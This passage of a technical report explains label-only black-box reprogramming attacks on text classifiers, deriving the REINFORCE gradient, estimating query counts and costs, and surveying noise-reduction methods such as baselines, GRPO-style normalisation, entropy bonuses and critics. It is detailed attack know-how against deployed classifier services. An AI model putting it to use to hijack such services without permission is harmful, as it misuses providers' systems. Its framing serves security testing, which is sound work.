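$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s r(t,s)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi(s \mid t;\theta).$$

The attacker cannot compute this sum. With 1,000 words to choose from and ten positions, there are $10^{30}$ sequences, and each would need a query. A sum can be estimated from samples if it has the form of an average, with each term weighted by its probability, but the factor $\pi$ has disappeared in the differentiation. The log-derivative step brings it back. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, and therefore $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this gives

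$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s \pi(s \mid t;\theta)\, r(t,s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(s \mid t;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(t,s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(s \mid t;\theta) \right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over sequences drawn from the program. Now the attacker can draw a few sequences, query the classifier with each, and average the results.

The program draws the word at each position independently of the others, given the text. The probability of a sequence is therefore the product of the probabilities of its words, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

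$$\log \pi(s \mid t;\theta) = \log \prod_i \pi_i(s_i) = \sum_i \log \pi_i(s_i).$$

This gives the formula that Neekhara and colleagues use:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(t,s) \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_i(s_i) \right].$$

The remaining derivative is simple. The probabilities at position $i$ come from a softmax over the scores $h_i$, with one score for each word in the vocabulary. For the word $n$,

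$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_i(s_i)}{\partial h_i^n} = \begin{cases} 1 - \pi_i^n & \text{if } n \text{ is the drawn word} \\ -\pi_i^n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each of the $k$ table rows that add up to $h_i$ receives the same change.

With a reward of +1, this update is the same one supervised training would make if the drawn sequence were labeled as the correct translation, and a reward of −1 reverses the update's direction.

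### One update by hand

Suppose the attacker wants to classify the Korean surname Oh, and the label mapping pairs Korean with ENTITY. To keep the table small, let the context size be 1 and the vocabulary be "who", "city" and "animal". The program draws "city" for the "O" and "animal" for the "h", so it sends "city animal" to the classifier. The reward is +1 if the classifier predicts ENTITY and −1 if it predicts LOCATION.

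The slope in the table is the derivative just given. The last two columns show the probabilities after one step of plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1, which is far too large for real training but makes the effect visible.

| Letter | Word | Probability before | Slope | After a reward of +1 | After a reward of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | who | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.283 | 0.677 |
| O | city (drawn) | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.564 | 0.122 |
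| O | animal | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.153 | 0.201 |
| h | who | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.134 | 0.274 |
| h | city | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.134 | 0.274 |
| h | animal (drawn) | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0.732 | 0.452 |

The sequence "city animal" had a probability of 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. A reward of +1 raises it to 0.41, and a reward of −1 lowers it to 0.06. With a learning rate of 0.01, the positive reward would raise it only to 0.182.

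The example also shows how crude the signal is. Both words receive the same reward, whichever of them determined the classifier's answer. If "city" led the classifier to answer LOCATION, the update still makes "animal" less likely for the "h", although "animal" may have been a good choice. A negative reward also doesn't show which word would have been better. For the letter "O", most of the probability taken from "city" goes to "who" because "who" was already the most likely word. Training works only because such errors partly cancel out over many texts and draws.

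### Why small perturbations fail with labels

BAR estimates a gradient by changing the program slightly and measuring the change in the loss. With only predicted labels, the closest substitute for the loss is the error rate. A slight change to the program usually changes none of the predictions, which makes the estimated gradient zero.

Occasionally a predicted label changes, and the gradient estimate is then very large. In BAR's autism experiments, the program had 148,203 trainable entries, the step size was 0.01 and each batch held 20 images. One changed label would alter the error rate by 0.05. Dividing by the step size gives 5, and BAR's formula then multiplies by the number of entries, so a single random direction would produce a gradient estimate with a length of about 741,000. Training would get no signal for long periods and occasionally make a very large jump.

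Ye and colleagues make this flatness precise for programs added to the input. For a fixed set of training inputs, they divide the space of possible programs into cells. Within a cell, every input keeps the same predicted label, so the error rate is constant and its gradient is zero. They count these cells to bound the number of ways a linear model can label the inputs, and they prove a similar bound for networks with $L$ hidden layers that set negative values to zero. For $m$ inputs and a program with $p$ adjustable numbers, the logarithm of this second bound grows roughly as $p(L+1)\log m$. The theorem doesn't give the size of the cells, so experiments are needed to find how far a program has to move before a label changes.

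Larger steps would cross more boundaries. Tsai and colleagues note that their estimator gives the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss, averaged over nearby programs. This average can have a slope even when the loss itself changes only in jumps. An attacker could therefore try BAR on labels with a much larger step, though this would blur the gradient. Tsai and colleagues trained only with scores, so their results don't show how well this would work.

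REINFORCE has the smoothing built in. For example, a program might send a single word, choosing "who" with probability 0.5, "city" with 0.3 and "animal" with 0.2, and earn +1 for "animal" and −1 for the others. The expected reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Raising the score of "animal" by 0.01 raises its probability to about 0.2016 and the expected reward to about −0.5968, so the slope is 0.32. An attacker who tried to measure this slope by making the change and drawing again with the same random numbers would get a different word only about once in 600 draws.

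REINFORCE finds the slope without making the change. The program draws "animal" with probability 0.2, in which case the reward times the slope for "animal" is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. It draws "who" or "city" with probability 0.8, in which case the product is (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.2. The average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is the true slope. The classifier only had to classify distinct whole words, and the attacker computed the effect of small changes in probability from the table.

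Because the program sends real words throughout training, it also can't come to depend on blends of words, as a program trained with Gumbel-Softmax can. But sampling helps only if some of the samples succeed. Suppose the untrained program sends random words and the classifier labels nearly all of them DESCRIPTION. For a text whose correct class is ENTITY, the program would then get a reward of −1 almost every time, and it would learn little until it happened to sample a sequence that the classifier labels ENTITY.

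### Another way to get a smooth objective from labels

Attacks that make an image classifier give a wrong answer face the same step-shaped objective, and some avoid it differently. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) observes that the usual objectives become "discontinuous step functions in the hard-label setting". It replaces them with the distance an image has to move in a chosen direction before its predicted label changes. This distance normally varies continuously with the direction, so zeroth-order optimisation can reduce it.

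The attacker measures the distance by binary search. If the label changes somewhere between 0 and 1, the attacker queries the image at 0.5, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth. Every evaluation of the distance requires such a search, so *Sign-OPT* (2019) aims to reduce the number of queries.

Both methods produce adversarial examples one image at a time. A reprogramming version would have to run a search for every training image and every change to the program. With BAR's 25 random directions and ten queries per search, one update would take 260 queries per image, compared with 26 when the model returns scores. This form of search does not work on text, because there is no input halfway between "city" and "who".

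If the program has very few settings, an attacker needs neither gradients nor rewards. In the digit experiment of Ye and colleagues, the program's only setting is which of four rotations to apply. Trying all four on 3,200 training images would take 12,800 queries, and the attacker could then pick the best rotation and label mapping by counting. Trying every setting is infeasible when the program is a table with hundreds of thousands of entries.

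### What scores would change

For text, scores would improve the reward, but sampling would still be necessary because the words are discrete. Suppose ENTITY is the right answer and the classifier predicts HUMAN for two different sequences, giving ENTITY a probability of 0.05 for the first and 0.45 for the second. The label-only reward is −1 for both. Using the probability of the right class as the reward would let the program learn that the second sequence was nearly right. The derivation above would still hold, because it doesn't assume that the reward is +1 or −1.

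*Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) applies this idea to a related problem. The method searches for a short string of tokens to put in front of every input to a language model. It keeps a probability distribution over candidate tokens for each position in the string, samples a string, and queries the model. It then computes a loss from the model's prediction and updates the distributions with a less noisy variant of REINFORCE. Because the string is the same for every input, there is far less to learn than in a table that translates each token according to its neighbours. The results therefore don't show that a finer reward would help reprogramming as much, though it seems unlikely to hurt if the scores are reliable.

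Hiding the scores has a bigger effect for images, because an attacker would have to change the training method and not just the reward. An attacker might be able to apply REINFORCE to images by drawing whole patterns from a distribution and rewarding the ones that lead to correct answers, but this has not been tested.

Services that return only labels may be less common than those that also return probabilities. In *Adapting in the Dark*, Zhang and colleagues looked at the interfaces of commercial services and treated access to probabilities but not raw scores as the realistic setting. Providers have a reason to hide raw scores, which contain information about how the classes relate and so help outsiders copy a model. Hiding the probabilities as well would disable zeroth-order attacks in their usual form, but the results of Neekhara and colleagues show that it would not rule out reprogramming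 a text classifier.

### What the attacker has to know

In a label-only attack, each query returns only the predicted label, but the attacker still needs some knowledge in advance. Neekhara and colleagues assume the attacker knows the vocabulary. The attacker also needs the list of classes for the label mapping and the maximum input length, because the program pads or cuts every text to that length.

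The vocabulary is the most demanding of these. The surname classifier uses 90 characters, most of which an outsider could guess. The film-review classifier's 10,000 words are harder to guess, but common English words would cover many of them. A word outside the list is usually wasted, because text classifiers commonly replace all unknown words with the same placeholder.

An attacker who has to guess a classifier's vocabulary could miss useful words. The published adversarial sequences for the question classifier include "cremat", "abb", "exp" and "def", which look like the question dataset's own codes for subtypes of question, with "cremat" for creative works and "abb" for abbreviations. An outsider would be unlikely to try "cremat". If the classifier's training texts included these codes, the codes would also be unusually strong signals of its classes, which would make it easier to reprogram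 than a classifier trained on the questions alone. A tester who wants to know whether a real service is vulnerable should therefore run the attack with a guessed vocabulary as well as the true one.

### Settings and query cost

Neekhara and colleagues ran the label-only attack on fifteen combinations of network, original task and new task. They used batches of eight texts, except in two attacks on film-review classifiers, where they used four. They trained with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.005 in eleven experiments and 0.01 in the other four. Adam adjusts each step to the size of recent gradients, so rewards of +10 and −10 would have trained the program in almost the same way as +1 and −1. They trained for up to 500 epochs, as in the white-box attack, and kept the version with the best validation accuracy.

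Limiting the film-review attack to the 1,000 most frequent words lets the program try each word much more often. The 1,600 training tweets contain about 15,500 words, so an untrained program that draws evenly from 1,000 words tries each one about 16 times per epoch across all the tweets. With 10,000 words, it would try each one fewer than twice. An attacker could also choose the words by something other than frequency. *Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* selects candidates by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two items occur together than they would by chance, but nobody has shown that this helps a reprogramming attack.

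The paper does not report the number of queries. The table gives an estimate, which assumes that the attacker draws one sequence per text in each epoch and completes all 500 epochs.

| New task | Training texts | Updates, in batches of eight | Estimated training queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic tweets | 1,600 | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| Names-5 | 3,632 | 227,000 | 1,816,000 |
| Questions | 4,361 | 273,000 | 2,180,500 |

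These are arithmetic estimates, and the true numbers could be higher or lower. Drawing several sequences per text would multiply the number of queries, and checking 400 validation texts after every epoch would add another 200,000. An attacker who stopped once validation accuracy levelled off would need fewer queries.

At the image services' prices of one to two dollars per thousand queries, training would cost $800 to $1,600 for the tweets and about $2,200 to $4,400 for the questions. With a limit of ten queries a second, it would take 22 hours for the tweets and two and a half days for the questions. In the film-review attack, the attacker has to train 4,775,000 table entries from the 800,000 answers, and learns from each answer only whether one sequence was right or wrong.

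The attack worked, with test accuracies between 68.6% and 95.0%, though training with gradients did better in all fifteen experiments. Neekhara and colleagues write that label-only training "requires careful hyper-parameter tuning for REINFORCE to work". It is hard to tell from their published settings what this tuning involved, because the learning rate is the same as for gradient training in twelve of the fifteen experiments. They list the final batch sizes and learning rates, but not how many others they tried or how often a run failed. A tester whose first attempt fails has therefore learned very little about whether the model can be reprogrammed.

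## Reducing the noise in REINFORCE training

REINFORCE gives the right gradient on average, but the estimate from a single batch can be far off. Much of this noise comes from giving every word in a sequence the same reward, although most of the words may have had no effect on the answer. Neekhara and colleagues suggested that better reinforcement-learning methods could make label-only training more stable, but left this to future work.

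For the surname Murphy, the published output is "world live exp city What university All is off". The classifier probably answered LOCATION because of "world" and "city", but a reward of +1 would make all nine words more likely. All ten published sequences end in "off", although the classifier assigned them to five different classes, so that word can't separate the classes. The changes to the probabilities of irrelevant words cancel out only over many texts, and usually not within a batch of eight.

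Early in training, the rewards also depend mostly on chance. Suppose the question classifier labels nearly every random string DESCRIPTION, which the label mapping pairs with Polish. Polish names then earn +1 and all other names −1, whatever words the program draws. Each reward changes the table even though it contains no information about the words.

The changes average zero, but a single run can still drift far. Suppose chance has raised an irrelevant word's probability to 0.9 in a text that always earns +1. Nine draws in ten raise the word's score slightly, and the tenth lowers it nine times as much. Until the program draws an alternative, the word keeps getting more likely and the alternatives are tried less often.

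*Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* provides some evidence that longer prompts make training noisier. Prompts of 75 tokens mostly scored lower than prompts of 50, but the gap narrowed as the number of queries grew. This would happen if each token added noise that further queries average out, although the paper also suggests that long prompts pick up noise from the training data.

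### What a noisy run looks like

The average reward may stay flat, or rise and then collapse. The program may also learn to produce one class for every input. With five equally common languages, always answering "Polish" earns an average of −0.6, the same as random guessing. The two look the same on the reward curve, so a tester should also count how often the classifier predicts each class.

Results may differ between random seeds, the numbers that initialize the random number generator. When Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed surname classifiers to sort questions, label-only training reached 95.0% on a bidirectional LSTM but only 68.6% on an ordinary LSTM. Gradient training exceeded 95% on both. They report one figure for each combination, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the network and how much from chance. Repeating each run with several seeds would show this,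 but it would take several times as many queries.

### Why subtracting a baseline is allowed

The standard remedy is to subtract a reference value $b$, the baseline, from the reward before computing the update. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the subtracted part averages zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(s \mid t;\theta)\right] = b\sum_s \pi(s \mid t;\theta)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s \mid t;\theta)}{\pi(s \mid t;\theta)} = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_s \pi(s \mid t;\theta) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

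The probabilities of all possible sequences always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof requires that the baseline $b$ not depend on the sampled sequence $s$, because otherwise $b$ could not be factored out of the sum. The baseline may depend on earlier rewards or on the text $t$. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a baseline that depends on the input text as the common choice.

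The effect on the noise is clearest when the choice of word doesn't matter. Suppose the program draws one of two words for a position, each with probability 0.5, and the classifier gives the same answer with either. The slope for the first word's score is +0.5 if the program draws that word and −0.5 if it draws the other. Multiplying the slope by a reward of +1 or −1 gives an update that is always 0.5 in size, with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.25.

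If the reprogrammed classifier is right with probability $p$, the mean reward is $2p-1$ and the variance of the reward is $4p(1-p)$. With the mean as the baseline, the variance of the update becomes

$$0.25 \times 4p(1-p) = p(1-p).$$

| Accuracy | Mean reward | Variance without a baseline | Variance after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
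| 80% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

At 50% accuracy, the mean reward is zero, so subtracting it as a baseline changes nothing. An attack on a two-class task such as the Arabic tweets starts near this accuracy, so the baseline would help little until training had improved the program. At 90% accuracy, the baseline removes almost two-thirds of the variance.

For a word that matters, subtracting the mean can increase the noise. In the earlier example of a program that sends a single word, only "animal" earns +1, and the mean reward is −0.6. Subtracting this mean raises the variance of the update for "animal" from 0.058 to 0.230, because the rare success now counts as 1.6 instead of 1. The total variance over the three words still falls, from 0.463 to 0.413. A baseline therefore helps most with sequences that contain many irrelevant words, which the text attack probably produces.

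### What each remedy costs in queries

Some remedies need no additional queries, and a tester who pays for queries should try those first.

| Remedy | Cost in queries | In the published attack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Four times as many per update to halve the noise | Batches of eight, or four in two attacks |
| Fewer permitted output words | None | Used on the film-review classifiers |
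| Running-average baseline | None | No baseline in the published formula |
| $K$ sequences per text, with a baseline from the other samples | $K$ times as many per text | Not among the published settings |
| Dividing by the spread of the rewards | None beyond the $K$ sequences | Not among the published settings |
| Entropy bonus | None | Not among the published settings |

Raising the batch size from 8 to 32 halves the standard deviation of the gradient. For the same number of passes through the data, the attacker makes the same number of queries but updates the program only a quarter as many times. A smaller learning rate has a similar effect, as it does with Gumbel-Softmax.

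Limiting the output words greatly reduces the number of draws the attacker needs to average out the noise. Suppose that, for a certain tweet, the classifier always gives the right answer with one word and gives it half the time with any other. If the program draws evenly from 1,000 words, the true slope for the good word is about 0.001, while an estimate from a single draw has a standard deviation of about 0.032. The attacker has to average about 1,000 draws to make the noise as small as the slope. It takes about 10,000 draws with 10,000 words, and about 100 with 100 words.

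This fits the prompt-learning researchers' report that a large list of candidate words made their training unstable and could make it diverge. They therefore kept the list between 50 and 200 words. In their main experiments, they learned 5,000 probabilities (100 candidates for each of 50 positions), compared with the 4,775,000 entries in the restricted film-review attack. But a short list may leave out the words that work best.

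A running average requires only some bookkeeping. After each batch, the attacker sets $b$ to, say, 95% of its old value plus 5% of the batch's mean reward. Similar baselines were familiar before the attack. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) trained a question-answering model with REINFORCE and subtracted a baseline reward predicted by linear regression.

Subtracting one average reward for all texts removes only part of the noise. In the example where the classifier always answers DESCRIPTION, the average is −0.6, so subtracting it leaves 1.6 for Polish names and −0.4 for the others. For the irrelevant 50:50 word, this lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.16. A separate baseline for each text would be +1 for Polish names and −1 for the others, which would remove all the noise from these rewards.

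An attacker could get such baselines without additional queries by storing a running average for each training text, because the published attack goes through the same texts for up to 500 epochs. The averages would lag behind the program as it improves, which would make them less accurate, but by the proof above they would not bias the gradient. Nobody appears to have tried this method in a reprogramming attack.

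### Several sequences for each text

Another way to get a baseline for each text is to draw $K$ sequences for it, query the classifier with all of them, and compare each reward with the average of the others:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

This leave-one-out baseline doesn't lag, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the program draws the other sequences independently. The table shows what each sequence contributes when $K$ is 4. The last two columns subtract the mean of all four rewards and divide by their standard deviation.

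| Right answers out of 4 | Leave-one-out, right sequence | Leave-one-out, wrong sequence | Normalised, right sequence | Normalised, wrong sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.67 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −2.00 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

When all four rewards are the same, the program doesn't change. This removes the noise from texts where the outcome doesn't depend on the words, but it also means the four queries don't improve the program.

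The baseline is noisy because it comes from only a few rewards. For the irrelevant 50:50 word, the average over $K$ sequences has a variance of $p(1-p)/(K-1)$, where $p$ is now the chance of success on that text. Without a baseline, the variance is $0.25/K$. With four sequences, the leave-one-out baseline reduces the variance from 0.0625 to 0.030 if the chance of success is 90%, but increases it to 0.083 if the chance is 50%. The baseline reduces the variance with four sequences only if the program is right on that text more than 75% or less than 25% of the time. With two sequences, the thresholds are 85% and 15%.

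*Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* uses this estimator in a slightly different form. It subtracts the mean of all the samples and divides the sum by one less than their number, which gives the same result as leaving each one out. The researchers adopted it because the plain estimator varied so much that training had trouble converging. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023) reuses it to choose material for prompts, though neither method is a reprogramming attack.

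For the Arabic tweets, drawing four sequences per text would raise the estimated number of training queries from 800,000 to 3.2 million over 500 epochs. The attacker could keep the total at 800,000 by training for only 125 epochs.

### GRPO and its corrections

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason, uses the same idea. The model answers each problem several times, a checker marks the answers, and training compares each mark with the group's average. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, as in the last two columns of the table. (It limits the size of each update as well, which is a separate matter.)

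The effect of the division is easiest to work out for right-or-wrong rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the update for the problem is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_{+}$ is the average log-probability gradient of the right answers and $\bar{s}_{-}$ that of the wrong ones. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, but rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same result because the division cancels the difference in scale. Without the division, the update is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so with eight answers, a problem with one right answer gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split one, compared with 66% when the division is included.

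GRPO therefore gives very hard and very easy problems more weight than they have in the plain success rate. A 2025 variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects this by removing the division. Bay and Yearick also prove that subtracting the group mean is equivalent to subtracting a leave-one-out baseline, up to a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb, so the division is what changes the quantity training maximises.

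Whether the additional weight helps depends on the goal. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems, each with a single adjustable number. GRPO raised the hardest quarter to an average success rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. Part of this difference may come from step size, since $\sigma$ is at most 0.5 and squaring it at least halves every step unless the learning rate compensates. The simulated problems share no parameters, while a reprogramming table uses the same rows for many texts.

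Groups with identical rewards become more common as training succeeds. If a text succeeds with probability $p$, the share of groups of size $G$ with identical rewards is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At 90% success, that is 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight. Another 2025 method, DAPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until it has groups with mixed rewards. It was the fastest method in the simulation, but it drew 3.5 times as many samples, which would be expensive for an attacker who pays for every query.

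Discarding groups also distorts the individual values. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that in the remaining mixed groups, an answer's reward minus the group mean is biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct it. This bias doesn't necessarily send training in the wrong direction. Without the division, the discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so replacing them with mixed groups only increases the text's weight. With groups of four, the weight rises by a factor of 2.9 at 10% success and 1.1 at 50%. *SocialRL* (2026) finds that with the division, the bias from using a finite group is inversely proportional to the group's size.

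*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two samples, the division preserves the sign of the difference between their rewards but not its size. An attacker who sees only labels loses nothing, because rewards of +1 and −1 can differ by only one amount. If the attacker sees scores, however, a rise in the right class's probability from 0.05 to 0.06 would count as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.45.

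These choices may matter less in practice than in theory. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several variants by training a model with about a billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO's accuracy was 52.9% and 54.4% with two seeds, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. The gap is no larger than the difference between seeds, and the runs were short. For reprogramming, leave-one-out without the division seems the better starting point because it keeps accuracy as the objective.

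### Keeping the program from settling too early

A baseline reduces the noise but doesn't stop the program from settling on a poor word by chance. An entropy bonus works against this by adding a reward for spreading the probability over many words. For position $i$, the entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_n \pi_i^n \log \pi_i^n,$$

and training maximises the expected reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy. With three words at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10. If the program has settled on one word at 0.98 and gives the others 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.11. The attacker computes the bonus and its gradient from the table, so it takes no queries.

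Unlike a baseline, the bonus changes the objective. If $\beta$ stays large, the program will keep drawing poor words because the objective rewards randomness. The attacker should therefore lower $\beta$ towards zero during training. The bonus can also keep the gradient noisy by keeping word probabilities closer to even. Without a baseline, an irrelevant choice between two words contributes a variance of 0.25 when their probabilities are split 50:50, but only 0.09 when they are split 90:10.

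### How RLPrompt stabilises its rewards

In *RLPROMPT*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied the related problem of generating prompts for a frozen language model. They trained a small layer inside another frozen model to produce prompts of two or five tokens. Instead of REINFORCE, they used soft Q-learning, whose objective includes an entropy bonus. They report that it often did better than common policy-gradient methods in preliminary tests.

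One of their tasks is to rewrite a review so that its sentiment changes. Some reviews need only a few new words and earn high rewards with almost any prompt, while others are harder. Deng and colleagues therefore draw four prompts for each review and normalise the rewards within that group:

$$z = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

This is the same normalisation that GRPO uses. The experiment compared training with and without it, using five seeds for each version and checking the reward every 50 steps. The normalised version reached higher rewards and varied less between seeds. The results are shown as curves, without a table of final scores.

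The soft Q-learning version without normalisation collapsed easily until its reward range was changed from 50–100 to −50–50. This change subtracts 75 from each reward and doubles the result, so a constant baseline was part of the fix. A baseline may also help REINFORCE, where all-positive rewards add noise too, but soft Q-learning uses rewards differently, so this is not a direct test.

For classification, Deng and colleagues shape the reward to prevent prompts that make the model give the same answer to every input. They subtract the probability of the most likely wrong label from that of the right label, then multiply the gap by 200 if the answer is right and by 180 if it is wrong. These weights hardly produce the sudden large increase for correct answers that they describe, since a gap of 0.01 gives a reward of 2 and a gap of −0.01 gives a reward of −1.8. In a comparison on film reviews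 and news topics, again run with five seeds and reported only as curves, training with the shaped reward found good prompts more consistently. Using the gap between the two probabilities may explain this better than the change in weight.

An attacker with label-only access can't compute the gap, but could still weight the rewards so that every class of the new task counts equally. If 60% of the texts belong to one of two classes, always choosing that class earns an average reward of 0.2 without the weights and 0 with them.

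Reward shaping can have side effects when it combines several goals. In *MORL-Prompt*, Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024) trained prompts to rewrite text in Shakespeare's style while keeping its content and making it positive. Training on the average of the three rewards gave a score of 79 for style but only 20 for content. Training on the product of the rewards gave a more even 58 and 35.

RLPrompt's stability also depends on many evaluations. In classification, it averages each prompt's reward over all training examples, 32 of them for a two-class task. With 16 prompts per step and 12,000 steps, this takes about 6.1 million evaluations of the language model, unless the software reuses stored results. A reprogramming attack can't average rewards this way, because its program produces a different sequence for each text.

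Soft Q-learning isn't necessary for good results. *Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* compares RLPrompt, which uses soft Q-learning, with its own method, which is close to plain REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline. Across eleven tasks, RLPrompt averaged 43.3 and the paper's method averaged 45.8.

### What the published attack used

Besides tuning, Neekhara and colleagues relied on the restricted vocabulary and on keeping the best version of each program. Keeping the best version protects against a collapse late in training but doesn't reduce the noise. Oddly, they used their smallest batches on film-review classifiers, where the large choice of words should have made the gradient especially noisy. They may have done this to save memory, since film reviews are long.

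The published gradient contains no baseline, but the training code may have used one, because programmers sometimes subtract a batch's mean reward without mentioning it. Anyone who repeats the attack with a baseline should check the training script before attributing a difference in results to that change. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code has not changed since October 2019.

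The reasons for using baselines, repeated sampling, normalisation and entropy bonuses in reprogramming therefore come from the mathematics and from related problems. A search for the released code by name finds no later run of the attack that uses any of these remedies, though someone may have published one without mentioning the code.

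## Critics and other methods from sequence generation

For future work, Neekhara and colleagues propose that attackers borrow methods for training text generators, and they cite two papers. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a second network to judge every word a generator might choose. In *Data Generation as Sequential Decision Making*, Bachman and Precup (2015) built an output in successive steps.

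The published results give a rough idea of how much accuracy could improve with better training. Over the fifteen experiments, label-only training was on average 9 percentage points less accurate than gradient training. The gap averaged 15 points on the surnames and questions, which have five and six classes, and 5 points on the two-class Arabic tweets.

### How a critic judges single words

The second network of Bahdanau and colleagues is called a critic, and the generator it judges is the actor. For each position $i$ and each possible word $a$, the critic estimates a value $Q_i(a)$. This is the average score the output will earn if the actor chooses that word and then continues as usual. If the actor chooses $a$ with probability $\pi_i(a)$, the gradient of the expected score is

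$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \sum_a Q_i(a)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_i(a)\right].$$

REINFORCE estimates the inner sum from the one word the actor sampled and the score that followed. The critic supplies a value for every word in the vocabulary, so the actor also learns about words it did not sample. This makes the gradient less noisy, but errors in the critic's values bias the gradient.

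The Korean surname Oh illustrates how this could help the label-only attack. As before, the program draws "city" for the "O" and "animal" for the "h". Suppose the classifier answers LOCATION whenever "city" appears, ENTITY if "animal" appears without "city", and HUMAN otherwise. The right answer is ENTITY, but the classifier answers LOCATION, so "city animal" gets a reward of −1.

| Letter | Word | Probability | True value | Slope using true values | Slope from REINFORCE |
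|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | who | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.140 | +0.50 |
| O | city (drawn) | 0.30 | −1.00 | −0.276 | −0.70 |
| O | animal | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.136 | +0.20 |
| h | who | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.104 | +0.20 |
| h | city | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.184 | +0.20 |
| h | animal (drawn) | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.288 | −0.40 |

For the "h", REINFORCE makes "animal" less likely, although it is the best choice. With the true values, "animal" becomes more likely and only "city" becomes less likely. The difficulty is that the attacker doesn't know the true values and has to learn them.

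### How Bahdanau and colleagues trained theirs

The main task was machine translation, scored with BLEU, which measures how much a translation's words and phrases overlap with those of a human reference translation. The critic reads the reference as well as the words generated so far, which is legitimate because the critic is needed only in training.

The obvious way to train a critic is to compare its value for each word with the final score, but that score also depends on all the later words. Bahdanau and colleagues instead use temporal-difference learning, which trains the critic towards its own prediction one word later:

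$$q_i = r_i + \sum_a \pi'_{i+1}(a)\, Q'_{i+1}(a).$$

Here $q_i$ is the target for the value of the word drawn at position $i$, and $r_i$ is any reward received at that position. The sum is the expected value of the next word.

A critic that learns from its own predictions can chase its own errors. The primes in the formula therefore mark delayed copies of the actor and the critic, which follow the originals slowly. With $\phi$ for the critic's parameters and $\phi'$ for those of the copy, the update is

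$$\phi' \leftarrow \gamma\phi + (1-\gamma)\phi'.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.001, the copy takes 1,000 updates to close 63% of a fixed gap. The actor's copy also generates the practice translations.

The critic sometimes gave very high values to words that the actor rarely tried, so a penalty pulls the values of all words at a position towards their mean. Scoring unfinished translations gives the critic a reward after each word, equal to the change in the score, rather than only at the end.

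Bahdanau and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. The scores below are the best on validation data within ten passes through the training set.

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Full method | 23.16 |
| No delayed copy of the actor | 22.88 |
| No rewards for unfinished translations | 22.61 |
| No penalty on the critic's values | 20.55 |
| Critic trained without temporal differences | 16.36 |
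| No delayed copy of the critic | 8.14 |

The paper's text attributes the collapse in the last row to the setting for the actor's copy, but its table shows that the critic's copy caused it. This also fits the text's description of the "target network" as crucial.

Training starts in two stages. The actor first learns to reproduce the reference translations, and the critic then learns from the output of this fixed actor. If both started at random, neither would have anything to learn from, because random translations receive almost no reward and a random critic's feedback is useless. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) reports that its later actor-critic method for sequences needed the same two stages. Continuing to train on the references also helped prevent divergence.

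### Results against REINFORCE

Bahdanau and colleagues compared their method with two versions of REINFORCE. One subtracts a simple learned baseline, and the other uses the critic's estimates as the baseline. The table gives BLEU scores for translations produced by always choosing the most likely next word.

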